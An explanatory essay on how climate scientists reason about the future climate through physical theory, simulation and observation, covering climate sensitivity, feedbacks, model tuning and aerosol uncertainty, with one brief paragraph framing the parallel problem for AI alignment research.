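# How climate science reasons about futures it cannot observe, and whether alignment research can do the same

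## What climate scientists want to know and cannot observe

Climate science studies how the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land together produce the Earth's climate, and how that climate changes. Before the Second World War, climatologists mostly classified climates and compiled weather statistics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science*, the present science emerged later in the century, when computers made it possible to solve the equations for the motion of air and water. *Climate Science* (2024), by the philosopher of science Wendy Parker, discusses three questions the field has tried to answer: how much the planet is warming, what is causing the warming, and what the climate will be like in the future. Measurements bear directly on the first question and, with more work, on the second, but scientists cannot yet measure the future climate.

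Some people need an answer anyway. London and the towns downstream sit behind 330 kilometres of river walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates, including the Thames Barrier, which closes against storm tides from the North Sea. Engineers designed the network in the twentieth century for the water levels they expected then. The Environment Agency expects the barrier to stop giving the required protection in about 2070, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, last updated in December 2025. Because design and construction take decades, the agency wants to choose between seven options by 2040, and it needs rights to land for all of them until it chooses. Some walls upstream must be about 50 centimetres higher by 2050. The plan protects more than 1.4 million people and £321 billion of property and is estimated to cost £16 billion, according to the IET's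 *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding*.

Those dates depend on projections of sea level, and they have already changed. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that when the Environment Agency revised its 2012 plan in 2023, it brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050 and the decision about the barrier from 2050 to 2040. The required heights stay the same when the projections change, so the agency mostly wants climate scientists to tell it when the river will reach a given level. The city floods if the date they give is too late, and a great deal of money is spent on construction before it is needed if the date is too early. The agency's ten-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100*, describes how the plan allows for some error by setting out alternative pathways, with rules for switching between them when projections change.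 The agency still has to build before it can observe the sea level it is building for.

### One planet and no control

A doctor can test a drug by giving it to one group of patients and withholding it from another. Climate scientists have only one Earth, so they cannot compare it with one where people never burned coal. Adding carbon dioxide to the air is a kind of experiment, but a poorly designed one, because air pollution, volcanic eruptions and small changes in the sun alter the climate at the same time.

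Carbon dioxide has not yet risen far enough for observations to settle the field's standard question, which is how much the planet would warm if the concentration doubled from its 1750 level. A doubling would bring it to about 558 parts per million. The average in 2025 was 426.8, or 153% of the 1750 level, according to *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency. All thermometer readings were therefore taken at concentrations well below a doubling. Many other instruments have a much shorter history than the thermometer. The satellite record of global sea level, for example, begins only in 1993, as WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) notes. For times before thermometers, researchers have to infer temperatures from ice cores, tree rings and sediments.

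The planet also responds slowly. If the concentration of carbon dioxide stopped rising tomorrow, the surface would keep warming, because the ocean takes up heat slowly and ice and land surfaces take time to adjust. Waiting to observe the result is a poor strategy, because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that nobody could quickly reverse any harmful effects.

The climate also fluctuates by itself. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) reports in *The first month above 2C* that November 2026 was 2.05 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, the first month above 2 °C in a record that starts in 1940. Much of the excess came from an exceptionally strong El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. El Niño brings no new heat to the planet but releases heat that the ocean already held, as WMO's head, Celeste Saulo, explains in Trapnell (2026), *El Niño to push 2026 among hottest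 years on record*. Hausfather calculates that the month was 0.59 °C above the long-term trend, which had risen by 0.34 °C in just under eleven years. At its current pace, the trend would take about 17 years to rise as much as El Niño raised temperatures in a few months. A graph that started in November 2026 might therefore show no warming until the 2040s, even though the planet was warming throughout.

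Climate scientists call such fluctuations, which the climate produces without any change imposed from outside, *internal variability*. To tell them apart from a lasting change, researchers have to know how large they normally are. Ideally, they would have thousands of years of detailed measurements from an undisturbed planet. Nobody has these, so researchers estimate internal variability largely from climate models, and the models differ considerably. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* warns of a potential circularity here and cites Cohn and Lins, who tested one set of data against several assumptions about how the climate behaves when left alone and found that the statistical significance of their result varied by 25 orders of magnitude.

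This is a weakness in a purely statistical argument, but the case for warming does not depend on statistics alone. The past twelve years were the twelve warmest on record, according to WMO's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026). If the air had warmed over that time only by taking heat from the ocean, the ocean should have cooled. Instead, WMO's preliminary figures indicate a tenth consecutive year of record ocean heat. Heat moving within the climate system cannot explain why both the air and the ocean warmed.

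### The basic terms

*Weather* is the state of the atmosphere at a place and time, such as 12 °C and 65% humidity in central London at 2 pm on 1 January 2015 (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Climate* is the statistics of weather, both averages and spread, usually over 30 years. We can predict that London will be colder in January 2050 than in July, but not whether it will rain there on a given afternoon that year. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny difference in its state today leads to entirely different weather some weeks later, but the statistics may still be predictable.

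The 30-year convention suits a stable climate better than the present one. By Hausfather's figures, the planet has warmed by about 0.28 °C per decade over the past three decades, so a 30-year window ends about 0.8 °C warmer than it began, and its average describes neither end. Some climate scientists would prefer much shorter windows, but El Niños would then affect the average more.

A house in winter, with its boiler running at a constant rate, can illustrate most of the other terms. If someone insulates the loft, less heat escapes than the boiler supplies, and the rooms warm until heat loss equals the boiler's output again. Adding the insulation is a *forcing*, a change in the energy budget imposed from outside. Climate scientists express forcings on the Earth in watts per square metre. Added carbon dioxide is a forcing, and so is the haze from a volcanic eruption, which reflects sunlight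 and cools the surface.

A *feedback* is a response to warming that strengthens it (a positive feedback) or weakens it (a negative feedback). If the people in the house get hot and open a window, that is a negative feedback. On the real planet, the melting of snow and ice is a positive feedback, because the darker ground or water underneath absorbs more sunlight and adds to the warming. Clouds also respond to warming, and their response remains the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of future warming, according to *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

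Climate scientists use two numbers to describe how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. *Equilibrium climate sensitivity* (ECS) is the global warming after carbon dioxide doubles and the climate settles. *Transient climate response* (TCR) is the warming at the moment of doubling when carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, compounded, which takes about 70 years. TCR is smaller than ECS because the ocean is still absorbing heat at that point. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate of ECS was 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, where "likely" means at least a two-in-three chance.

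Scientists cannot measure either number directly. TCR is defined for a hypothetical scenario in which carbon dioxide rises by exactly 1% a year and nothing else changes. Measuring ECS would require doubling carbon dioxide, holding it at that level and waiting for centuries. ECS also excludes the response of the ice sheets, which take even longer to adjust. The IPCC calls the warming that includes them Earth system sensitivity.

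Internal variability can raise surface temperatures without adding heat to the climate system as a whole. El Niño does roughly this when heat stored in the ocean warms the air above it. In the same way, opening the door to a warm cellar heats the kitchen, although the house holds no more heat than before.

A *climate model* is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land that produces climate statistics under given forcings. It divides the planet into cells, around 150 kilometres across in the global models of 2020, and calculates how heat, air and moisture move between them in time steps of about half an hour. Clouds are far smaller than these cells, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas called *parameterisations*. They then adjust the uncertain numbers in these formulas until the model's output matches chosen observations, a process called *tuning*.

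Modellers can test a model by running it over a past period and comparing the results with what happened. This is a *hindcast*. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so that others can compare the results. One standard experiment is a hindcast of the twentieth century with the forcings that actually occurred. An *out-of-sample test* is stricter because it compares a model with data that nobody used to build or tune it. A model that matches the data used to tune it may represent the climate well or may only have been adjusted to fit, so a match with unused data is better evidence. A hindcast can be an out-of-sample test only if the modellers kept the observed outcome out of the model, and everyone who builds a climate model already knows roughly how the climate changed in the twentieth century.

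### Projections and forecasts

Weather forecasters start from the atmosphere as it is today and say what it will do. Decisions made about power stations this week will not change whether it rains on Thursday. The IPCC uses *prediction* or *forecast* in the same way for climate, to mean an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state, over a season or perhaps a decade. Hausfather makes an informal forecast when he writes that another month or two above 2 °C would not be surprising before the present El Niño ends.

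A *projection* states what would happen if emissions or forcings followed a given path. The modeller does not claim that they will. For example, *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (Xinhua, July 2026) reported on a study by the University of Bristol and the Met Office, Britain's weather service. The study projected that about 1.4 million more people in Britain could face coastal flooding risks by 2200 if countries meet their current emissions pledges. The researchers did not claim that countries will meet the pledges, because that depends on governments and voters, whose decisions are not described by the equations for air and water.

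The same study has a second "if", which is whether the ice sheets are stable. In most of its results the sea around Britain rises by 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300, but in a worst case that allows for unstable ice sheets it rises by more than 15 metres. People can choose how much they emit, but the uncertainty about ice sheets comes from a gap in knowledge of the physics. Planners have to treat the two differently, since research may close that gap but will not show what a parliament will do in 2060.

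The distinction also affects how each is tested. A forecast of rain is wrong if the day stays dry, but a projection remains untested if emissions follow a different path from the one it assumed. Testing the model behind it then requires putting in the forcings that actually occurred. Extrapolating the recent trend is a different method from either. Hausfather uses it to estimate that the long-term average will reach 2 °C between 2043 and 2047, and explicitly calls the dates extrapolations. They are based on the slope of the trend, not on physics, and would miss any change in that slope.

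### Theory, simulation and observation

Climate scientists have three sources of knowledge about the future climate, which they cannot observe: physical theory, simulation, and observations of the climate so far. From theory alone, they can establish that added carbon dioxide warms the surface, and roughly by how much, but they cannot follow every cloud and current that modifies the result. With simulation alone, they can work out what a large set of equations implies for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but they cannot tell whether the modellers left something out. From observations alone, they can learn only what the climate has done under the one history of forcings that happened.

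In practice researchers seldom use any of them alone, and the boundaries between them are blurred. ERA5, the dataset behind the figure for November 2026, is a *reanalysis*. Its producers combine millions of measurements with short forecasts from a physics-based model, which fill in places that had no instruments. Hausfather cautions that datasets have differed by as much as 0.1 °C in recent years, twice the margin by which November passed 2 °C, so other groups may find that the month stayed below 2 °C.

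Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than today's. Much of it deals with existing systems, which researchers can train, question and examine internally, but some of it has to deal with systems that nobody has built. A developer may want to give a future system work that people cannot check, or access to things it could damage beyond repair. The developer would want good grounds for trusting that system before switching it on, and by then it may be late to start looking for a method of getting them. Experiments on present systems are the obvious place to begin, but nobody can yet observe how far their results hold for a much more capable system.

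## What physical theory gives before any simulation

The Earth gains energy as sunlight and loses it as reflected sunlight and as infrared radiation, the invisible heat that every warm object gives off. Almost no other energy enters or leaves, so the planet's energy budget is far simpler than its weather, and physicists can work out much of it by hand.

Call the imbalance N. It is the energy coming in minus the energy going out, in watts per square metre, and in a settled climate it is zero. Added carbon dioxide absorbs some of the outgoing infrared, so less energy leaves and N rises by an amount F, the forcing. The planet then gathers heat and warms, and a warmer planet radiates more. Write λ for the change in N that comes with each degree of warming. After a warming of ΔT,

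N = F + λΔT

The feedback parameter λ is negative, because warming increases the loss of energy. The planet goes on warming until the extra loss equals the forcing and N is zero again, which happens when ΔT = −F/λ. If F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, that warming is the equilibrium climate sensitivity:

ECS = −F/λ

In *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance*, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) add a term for internal variability to the first equation, because exchanges with the deep ocean can shift N by as much as 0.2 watts over 15 years. Researchers can measure N from the heat that builds up in the ocean and, since 2000, from satellites. They cannot directly observe the forcing or the planet's response to it, as Wu, Gregory and colleagues (2025) note in *Time-varying global energy budget since 1880*, so both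 have to come from physics.

### Working the numbers

Physicists have measured in the laboratory which infrared wavelengths carbon dioxide absorbs, and they can add up the effect through the atmosphere layer by layer. Doubling carbon dioxide gives a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. Infrared from the ground mostly does not reach space. The radiation that escapes comes on average from air at some height H. Hansen and his co-authors write the surface temperature as the temperature of that air plus H times the rate at which air cools with height, about 5 to 6 °C per kilometre. The escaping radiation corresponds to a temperature of about −18 °C and the surface averages about 15 °C, so H is roughly 6 kilometres. Adding carbon dioxide produces a forcing because it raises H to where the air is colder and radiates less. Everything below then has to warm until as much radiation escapes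 as before.

A first estimate of λ assumes that the planet's only response to warming is to radiate more. Radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so warming by one degree from 255 kelvin (−18 °C) adds about 3.8 watts to the roughly 240 watts leaving each square metre. Detailed calculations give about 3.2, partly because some of the escaping radiation comes from high layers that do not warm with the surface. With λ at −3.2, doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3.7/3.2, or about 1.2 °C.

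Other feedbacks bring λ nearer to zero. If together they add 2.0, λ is −1.2 and the warming is 3.1 °C. The table shows the warming for nearby values.

| λ (watts per square metre per °C) | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| −3.2 | 1.2 °C |
| −1.6 | 2.3 °C |
| −1.2 | 3.1 °C |
| −0.8 | 4.6 °C |
| −0.4 | 9.3 °C |

Moving λ by 0.4 away from zero lowers the middle estimate by 0.8 °C, but moving it by 0.4 towards zero raises the estimate by 1.5 °C, and another 0.4 adds more than 4 °C. A symmetrical error in λ therefore leaves more room for error above the middle estimate of warming than below it. This is the main reason climate scientists have found high values of ECS so hard to exclude. They have to show that λ is not −0.8, which is difficult because λ is the smallish remainder after large terms of opposite sign have mostly cancelled.

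### The feedbacks

Water vapour is the largest positive feedback. It is a greenhouse gas, and laboratory physics shows that air can hold about 7% more of it for each degree of warming. A further claim is that the air will actually take up the extra vapour, so that relative humidity, the vapour in the air as a share of the most it could hold, stays roughly constant. *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* (Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy, 2022) defends this claim. If the absolute amount of vapour stayed constant instead, some air in a colder climate would contain more than it can hold, and there is no good reason to treat warming differently from cooling. Relative humidity also changes little between summer and winter. Several generations of models, and observations after the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, have supported the assumption. *On the Relative Humidity of the Atmosphere* (Pierrehumbert,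 Brogniez and Roca, 2007) notes that water vapour amplifies the response to virtually every forcing, including a brighter sun, and not only to carbon dioxide.

The water vapour feedback also amplifies the other feedbacks. Another feedback that raises λ by 0.4 adds less than 0.2 °C of warming if λ starts at −3.2, but 0.8 °C if water vapour has already raised λ to −1.6, doubling the warming. Jeevanjee and colleagues argue that an ECS near 4 °C would be far less likely without the water vapour feedback.

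The lapse rate is the rate at which air cools with height. In the tropics, rising moist air releases heat as its vapour condenses. Warmer air carries more vapour and releases more heat, so the upper air warms more than the surface and radiates the surplus to space. This negative feedback follows from the well-tested physics of condensation. Further from the equator, storms and large-scale winds shape the lapse rate, and researchers have no such simple argument. The water vapour and lapse rate feedbacks partly offset each other, because upper air that warms more also holds more vapour, so researchers know their sum better than either one.

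Theory is enough to establish that the feedback from snow and ice is positive. Its size depends on where the snow lies and how much sunlight and cloud cover that place gets.

Physical theory is weakest on clouds. Low, thick clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, while high, thin ones let most sunlight in and trap infrared. If we knew how clouds would change, we could fairly easily use the energy budget to calculate the effect on temperature. But clouds form where air reaches saturation locally, which depends on air motions from metres to kilometres across, so knowing that average relative humidity stays constant hardly helps to predict them. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated the combined water vapour and lapse rate feedback at +1.3 W/m² per °C, the snow and ice feedback at about +0.35 and the cloud feedback at about +0.4, and only the cloud range included values below zero.

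### Arrhenius and the Moon

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896), he calculated how much the surface temperature would change if the air held less or more carbon dioxide ("carbonic acid"). To do this, he needed to know how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb the infrared that the Earth gives off. He could not afford the apparatus to measure it, so he used the astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of heat from the full Moon. The Moon's rays passed through more air, and therefore more carbon dioxide, when the Moon was low, and the amount of water vapour also varied with each night's humidity. Arrhenius compared the readings in 21 groups of wavelengths to estimate how much each gas absorbed.

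He then worked through the globe by latitude band and season. For each, he calculated a temperature change, raised or lowered the water vapour to keep relative humidity constant, and calculated again. He found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the area near the equator by about 5 °C and latitudes 60 to 70 degrees north by about 6 °C. He also noticed that when carbon dioxide increases by equal ratios, temperature rises by nearly equal steps. By this rule, which physicists still use, the 53% increase in carbon dioxide since 1750 already supplies about 61% of the forcing from a doubling.

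Arrhenius's estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is nearly twice the present best estimate. He regarded his figures for a doubling as extrapolations and thought they were probably too high. He had no direct laboratory measurements at wavelengths beyond about 9.5 micrometres, although carbon dioxide's main absorption band is at 15 micrometres. He also assumed that clouds, winds and ocean currents would not change.

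### One column of air

For decades afterwards, most people who worked on the problem calculated an energy budget for the ground. In 1963 the German meteorologist Fritz Möller found that the answer varied greatly with the assumptions, and wrote that the carbon dioxide theory of climate change "becomes very questionable", as Mitchell recounts in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*. Jeevanjee and colleagues explain that this approach failed because the ground and the air just above it exchange heat so readily that neither can warm far without the other. A budget for the ground that holds this exchange constant can give almost any answer. The relevant energy balance is at the top of the atmosphere.

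Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at a US government laboratory, built this into a computer model of a single column of air that represented the global average, without winds, seasons or geography. For each layer they computed the radiation that water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone absorb and emit, and stepped the temperatures forward in time until the column settled. Whenever the temperature fell by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, they reset it to that rate to represent the effect of rising warm air. Doubling carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the surface by 2.36 °C, and halving it to 150 cooled the surface by 2.28 °C, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021). The warming was about twice as large with constant relative humidity as with a constant amount of vapour.

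When they left clouds out, the result came close to today's estimate of 3 °C, partly by luck. Jeevanjee and colleagues note that the model omitted the positive feedbacks from clouds and snow, and that errors in its radiation calculation, which Manabe later corrected, happened to compensate. The match is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The 1967 paper contained a better test, which depended less on getting the total right.

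### A warmer surface under a colder stratosphere

The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and the stratosphere lies above it, up to about 50 kilometres. In Manabe and Wetherald's column, extra carbon dioxide warmed the troposphere and cooled the stratosphere, and the cooling grew with height. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that a stronger sun should have warmed both layers. The two explanations of a warming surface therefore imply opposite temperature changes 40 kilometres up.

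The stratosphere gets most of its heat from ozone, which absorbs sunlight, and loses heat as carbon dioxide radiates infrared to space. With more carbon dioxide it loses heat more effectively, and cools until gains and losses match. This account is right as far as it goes, but it does not say how large the cooling is. Cohen, Pincus and Polvani (2026) supplied a theory for that only this May, in *Stratospheric cooling and amplification of radiative forcing with rising carbon dioxide*. At any height, carbon dioxide radiates well to space only at wavelengths where the air above is neither too opaque nor too transparent. In the upper stratosphere, a doubling widens that set of wavelengths by 0.3 in logarithmic terms, or about a third. Their estimate of the temperature change is

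ΔT ≈ −(0.4/4) × 0.3 × 260 K ≈ −8 K

where 260 K is the temperature up there. The 4 is there because emission at these wavelengths rises by about 4% for each 1% rise in temperature, and the 0.4 is the share of the change in infrared cooling that comes from carbon dioxide instead of ozone and water vapour. Near the bottom of the stratosphere the cooling is close to zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a gas with a different absorption spectrum could warm parts of the stratosphere, so the cooling is a mark of carbon dioxide and not of greenhouse gases in general. It also raises the forcing by about half, an effect that the figure of 3.7 watts already includes.

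When Manabe and Wetherald published, nobody had a long record of temperatures at those heights. The satellite series that later provided one began in 1979. Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023), in *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature*, examined the unbroken part of it, from 1986 to 2022. The layer between 25 and 50 kilometres had cooled by 1 to 2 °C, more at the top than at the bottom, while the troposphere had warmed. The cooling trends were more than ten times as large as those climate models produce over 37 years with no change in forcing. Some caution is warranted because these estimates of internal variability come from models, but the models would have to underestimate it by a factor of ten for it to explain the cooling.

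Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere, especially the lower part, and industrial chemicals destroyed some of the ozone layer in the late twentieth century. The layer has begun to recover since governments restricted those chemicals. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026) report in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* that the cooling of the lower stratosphere has weakened accordingly, while the cooling higher up has continued, which ozone loss alone would not cause. However, the models in the 2023 study showed, on average, more stratospheric cooling and more tropospheric warming than the satellites recorded.

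A US Department of Energy review nevertheless disputed the match. The physicist Steven Koonin, who co-wrote the review, also showed an audience a graph in which the tropical lower stratosphere warmed by about 0.27 °C per decade. *Koonin's Temperature of the LOL Stratosphere* (2026), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, compares this with satellite trends of no more than 0.1 °C per decade in either direction. John Christy, another co-author of the review, has confirmed that the graph's data were wrong.

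### Where theory runs out

A single-column model cannot show how warming differs between the tropics and the poles. When Manabe and Wetherald moved to a three-dimensional model in 1975, the warming was larger at high latitudes, where snow retreated and stable air kept the heat near the ground. The model's water cycle also grew stronger. Theory partly constrains total global rainfall, because the atmosphere has to radiate away the heat that condensation releases, but where the rain falls depends on winds. Between 2002 and 2022, the lower stratosphere warmed over the southern subtropics and cooled over Antarctica, the reverse of what researchers expected in both places. Eos' *Southern Hemisphere Subtropical Lower Stratosphere Is Warming* describes how Sweeney and colleagues traced this to a slowdown in the circulation of stratospheric air, which global energy budgets do not include.

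Even the global equation has a weakness, because it treats λ as a constant. Wu and colleagues find that the imbalance closely followed the forcing from 1880 to 1980 but was less than half the forcing in 2000–2020. The two periods imply very different amounts of future warming, and Wu and colleagues do not yet know why the relation changed.

The IPCC's 2021 range for the cloud feedback ran from about −0.1 to +0.9. In the worked example, λ is −1.2, which includes +0.4 from clouds. If every other term is exactly right, doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by 2.3 °C when the cloud feedback is zero and by 4.6 °C when it is 0.8.

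## How a climate simulation is built and tuned, and what a match with data proves

To narrow the range for the cloud feedback, climate scientists need a model that computes winds, moisture and ocean temperatures across the planet. The model represents clouds with formulas called parameterisations, which physics only partly determines. Much of the debate about what a climate model can prove stems from these formulas.

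### A cloud in a grid cell

*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (2017), by Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, gives the typical cell width in global models as 25 to 300 kilometres. A model with cells 100 kilometres wide and 50 layers of air has about 51,000 columns and two and a half million cells. Each cell holds a single value for temperature, pressure, humidity and each direction of wind. At every half-hour step, the computer solves equations for the conservation of momentum, mass and energy. Air accelerates from high pressure towards low, the Earth's rotation bends its path, and it carries heat and moisture into neighbouring cells. A simulated century takes about 1.75 million steps. The equations are standard fluid physics, but the results are approximate because the computer solves them only at the points of a grid.

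Suppose one of these cells lies over the tropical Atlantic and contains a cloud one kilometre wide. The cloud covers less than a ten-thousandth of the cell, and the fluid equations cannot produce it because the model has no air motions smaller than the grid. To fit even five cells across the cloud, modellers would need a spacing of 200 metres. That would mean 250,000 times as many columns and time steps about 500 times shorter, which together require roughly 125 million times as much computing.

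One small cloud hardly affects the energy budget, but a couple of thousand of them do. The modeller therefore needs a parameterisation that estimates their combined effect from the cell's averages. A common formula for the share of the cell under cloud is

C = 1 − √[(1 − r) / (1 − r₀)]

where r is the cell's relative humidity and r₀ is the humidity at which clouds start to form somewhere inside it. With r at 80% and r₀ at 70%, C is 18%, so the model puts about 1,800 square kilometres of cloud in the cell without giving it a position. If the modeller raises r₀ to 75%, the cloud cover falls to 11%.

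Modellers can't look up the right r₀, because it depends on how patchy the moisture is across 100 kilometres of air, which differs from place to place. Other schemes represent the air rising into the clouds as a single average plume, and they need a number for how quickly the plume mixes with its surroundings. Modellers can get a plausible range for such numbers from very detailed simulations of a small patch of sky. Some groups now train neural networks to replace the formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares building a parameterisation to an engineering problem, because the modeller wants an adequate substitute for the process and builds it partly from theory and partly from observations.

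### Ocean, control run and historical run

The ocean has its own grid and fluid equations. A program called the coupler passes heat, fresh water and the drag of the wind down to the ocean, passes sea surface temperatures back up, and converts values between the two grids. Modellers then run the combined model under the conditions of about 1850 until its parts come into balance. This spin-up covers hundreds to thousands of simulated years and takes weeks to months of real time, according to *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020).

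The control run continues from there while greenhouse gases, sunlight and other outside influences stay constant. A steady drift in temperature shows that the model's parts are still out of balance or that the program is losing or creating energy. Without a drift, the ups and downs are the model's estimate of internal variability.

For the historical run, modellers start from a state in the control run and add the changes in greenhouse gases, air pollution, volcanic eruptions and sunlight since 1850. The simulated El Niños do not occur in the same years as the real ones, because the atmosphere is chaotic and the run did not start from the actual weather of 1850. If two runs of one model differ only in their starting state, their warming over a century typically differs by around 0.1 °C, so even a perfect model could miss the observed warming by that much. A projection is the same kind of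 run, but with assumed future changes in greenhouse gases and the other inputs.

### Adjusting the parameters

Modellers first have to get the model's temperature right. An error of one watt per square metre in a model's energy balance typically shifts its global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds have a net cooling effect of about 20 watts per square metre, and observations leave an uncertainty of several watts. Cloud formulas that agree with every observation could therefore still make the model several degrees too hot or too cold.

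Modellers adjust the uncertain cloud parameters until the model's energy balance is right. In an example from Hourdin and colleagues, making ice crystals fall faster thins the high ice clouds, so the model absorbs more sunlight but also loses more infrared. Modellers first tune single parameterisations, then the atmosphere and ocean separately, and finally the whole coupled system.

Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 reported adjusting parameters. Of 26 possible targets, the net energy flow at the top of the atmosphere was the most important, with 70% of centres calling it decisive. Centres most often adjusted the physics of cloud droplets and ice crystals (65% did so frequently), followed by convection and cloud fraction (52% each). They disagreed about whether to use twentieth-century warming as a target. 35% of centres rated it very important or decisive,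 and 30% would not consider it at all. Some modellers want to keep the temperature record as an independent test, while others think it is too valuable to ignore.

Tuning cannot make a model match everything. Many models wrongly produce two bands of heavy rain in the tropical Pacific, one on each side of the equator, and tuning often fails to fix this. Improving one feature also tends to make another worse. For example, when modellers make tropical rainfall vary more realistically from week to week, its long-term average often becomes less accurate. These limits are mildly reassuring, because we would learn nothing from a model's match with data if it could be tuned to match any data.

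Tuning risks what Hourdin and colleagues call overtuning, where a model gets something right only because one error cancels another. A better cloud formula can then make the model's results worse, because it removes only one of the two errors. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg regard this as a deep problem. Modellers adjust each component to compensate for faults in the others, so it is hard to tell which component caused a simulation to go wrong. A partial remedy is history matching, in which modellers rule out clearly unacceptable parameter values instead of looking for the best ones.

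Judging a match with data requires knowing what the modellers tuned, but the centres in CMIP5 did not have to document their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that many modellers regard tuning as tinkering that does not belong in a scientific paper, and that some fear giving arguments to people who reject climate projections. RealClimate discussed a press report that Britain's Met Office kept quiet to protect its forecasting business, and said this would be worrying if true. Some omissions are more innocent, because it is unclear what counts as tuning. A modeller who knows the temperature record may choose one formula over another partly because it gives a better curve, without making a formal comparison.

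### A model tuned to match the record

Modellers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg have been unusually open about how they tuned their atmosphere model. In 2013 they corrected some programming errors in it, and soon found that its equilibrium climate sensitivity had doubled to about 7 °C. Low clouds over the tropical oceans vanished too readily as the sea warmed, which let in more sunlight. Even the previous version, with a sensitivity of 3.5 °C, had warmed more than the real planet did during the twentieth century. The modellers did not want to restore the errors, so they decided to tune the sensitivity down. They aimed for about 3 °C and discussed accepting nothing above 4 °C.

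Measuring a model's ECS normally requires a spun-up ocean and then 150 simulated years. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a shortcut that ran overnight. They simulated the atmosphere alone for about ten simulated years over a sea surface at observed temperatures, repeated the run with the sea surface 4 °C warmer, and calculated the feedback parameter λ from the change in the energy balance. Halving λ doubles ECS, so they could estimate the new model's ECS by comparing its λ with the old model's.

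The most effective adjustment was to make the plumes of rising air that produce small clouds mix faster with their surroundings. A plume then loses buoyancy sooner, rains out less of its water and leaves more moisture between one and three kilometres up, so clouds form at those heights as well as near the surface. In a warmer climate the low clouds still shrink, but the higher ones grow, and the two changes roughly offset each other. Raising the mixing rate tenfold largely removed the excess sensitivity.

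The model's equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) gradually rose back to nearly 5 °C, and one set of changes that lowered it again left Arctic sea ice too thin and tropical land too dry. The final model had an ECS of about 2.8 °C. In 100 historical runs, its average warming followed the observed record closely, and observed temperatures only occasionally fell outside the range of the runs.

Mauritsen and Roeckner lowered their model's sensitivity to match the temperature record. They admit they chose 3 °C from collective experience, without elaborate calculation. RealClimate thought it reasonable to reject a sensitivity as high as 7 °C, because plenty of other evidence rules it out, but not to tune to a specific value. Either way, nobody can now cite this model's ECS as independent evidence that the Earth's is near 3 °C. Other centres may have quietly discarded very sensitive models too.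 Mauritsen and Roeckner note that earlier rounds of CMIP contained fewer of them than expected from chance variation in the feedbacks, though they cannot say how common the practice is.

### How aerosols can hide a high sensitivity

The modellers in Hamburg could also have matched the record by leaving the sensitivity high and increasing the cooling from aerosols. Aerosols are fine particles, many from burning coal and oil, that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. They have offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases, but nobody knows precisely how much. The IPCC's 2021 range for their forcing was −1.7 to −0.4 watts per square metre.

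The energy budget equation from the previous section, N = F + λΔT, shows why this matters. While the planet is warming, most of the imbalance N goes into the deep ocean, at a rate roughly proportional to the warming so far. Writing N as κΔT and rearranging gives

ΔT = F / (κ − λ)

In climate models, κ ranges from about 0.5 to 1.2, and λ from −0.6 to −1.8. The table gives worked examples for two invented models, both with a κ of 0.8.

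| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing so far without aerosols (W/m²) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Aerosol forcing so far (W/m²) | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| λ (W/m² per °C) | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| ECS | 2.8 °C | 5.3 °C |
| Warming so far | 0.8 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Warming if total forcing reaches 5.0 W/m² and the aerosols are gone | 2.4 °C | 3.3 °C |

Someone who compared only the total warming with observations could not tell the two models apart. Their projections still differ by almost a degree, because greenhouse gases stay in the air while governments are cleaning up the aerosols.

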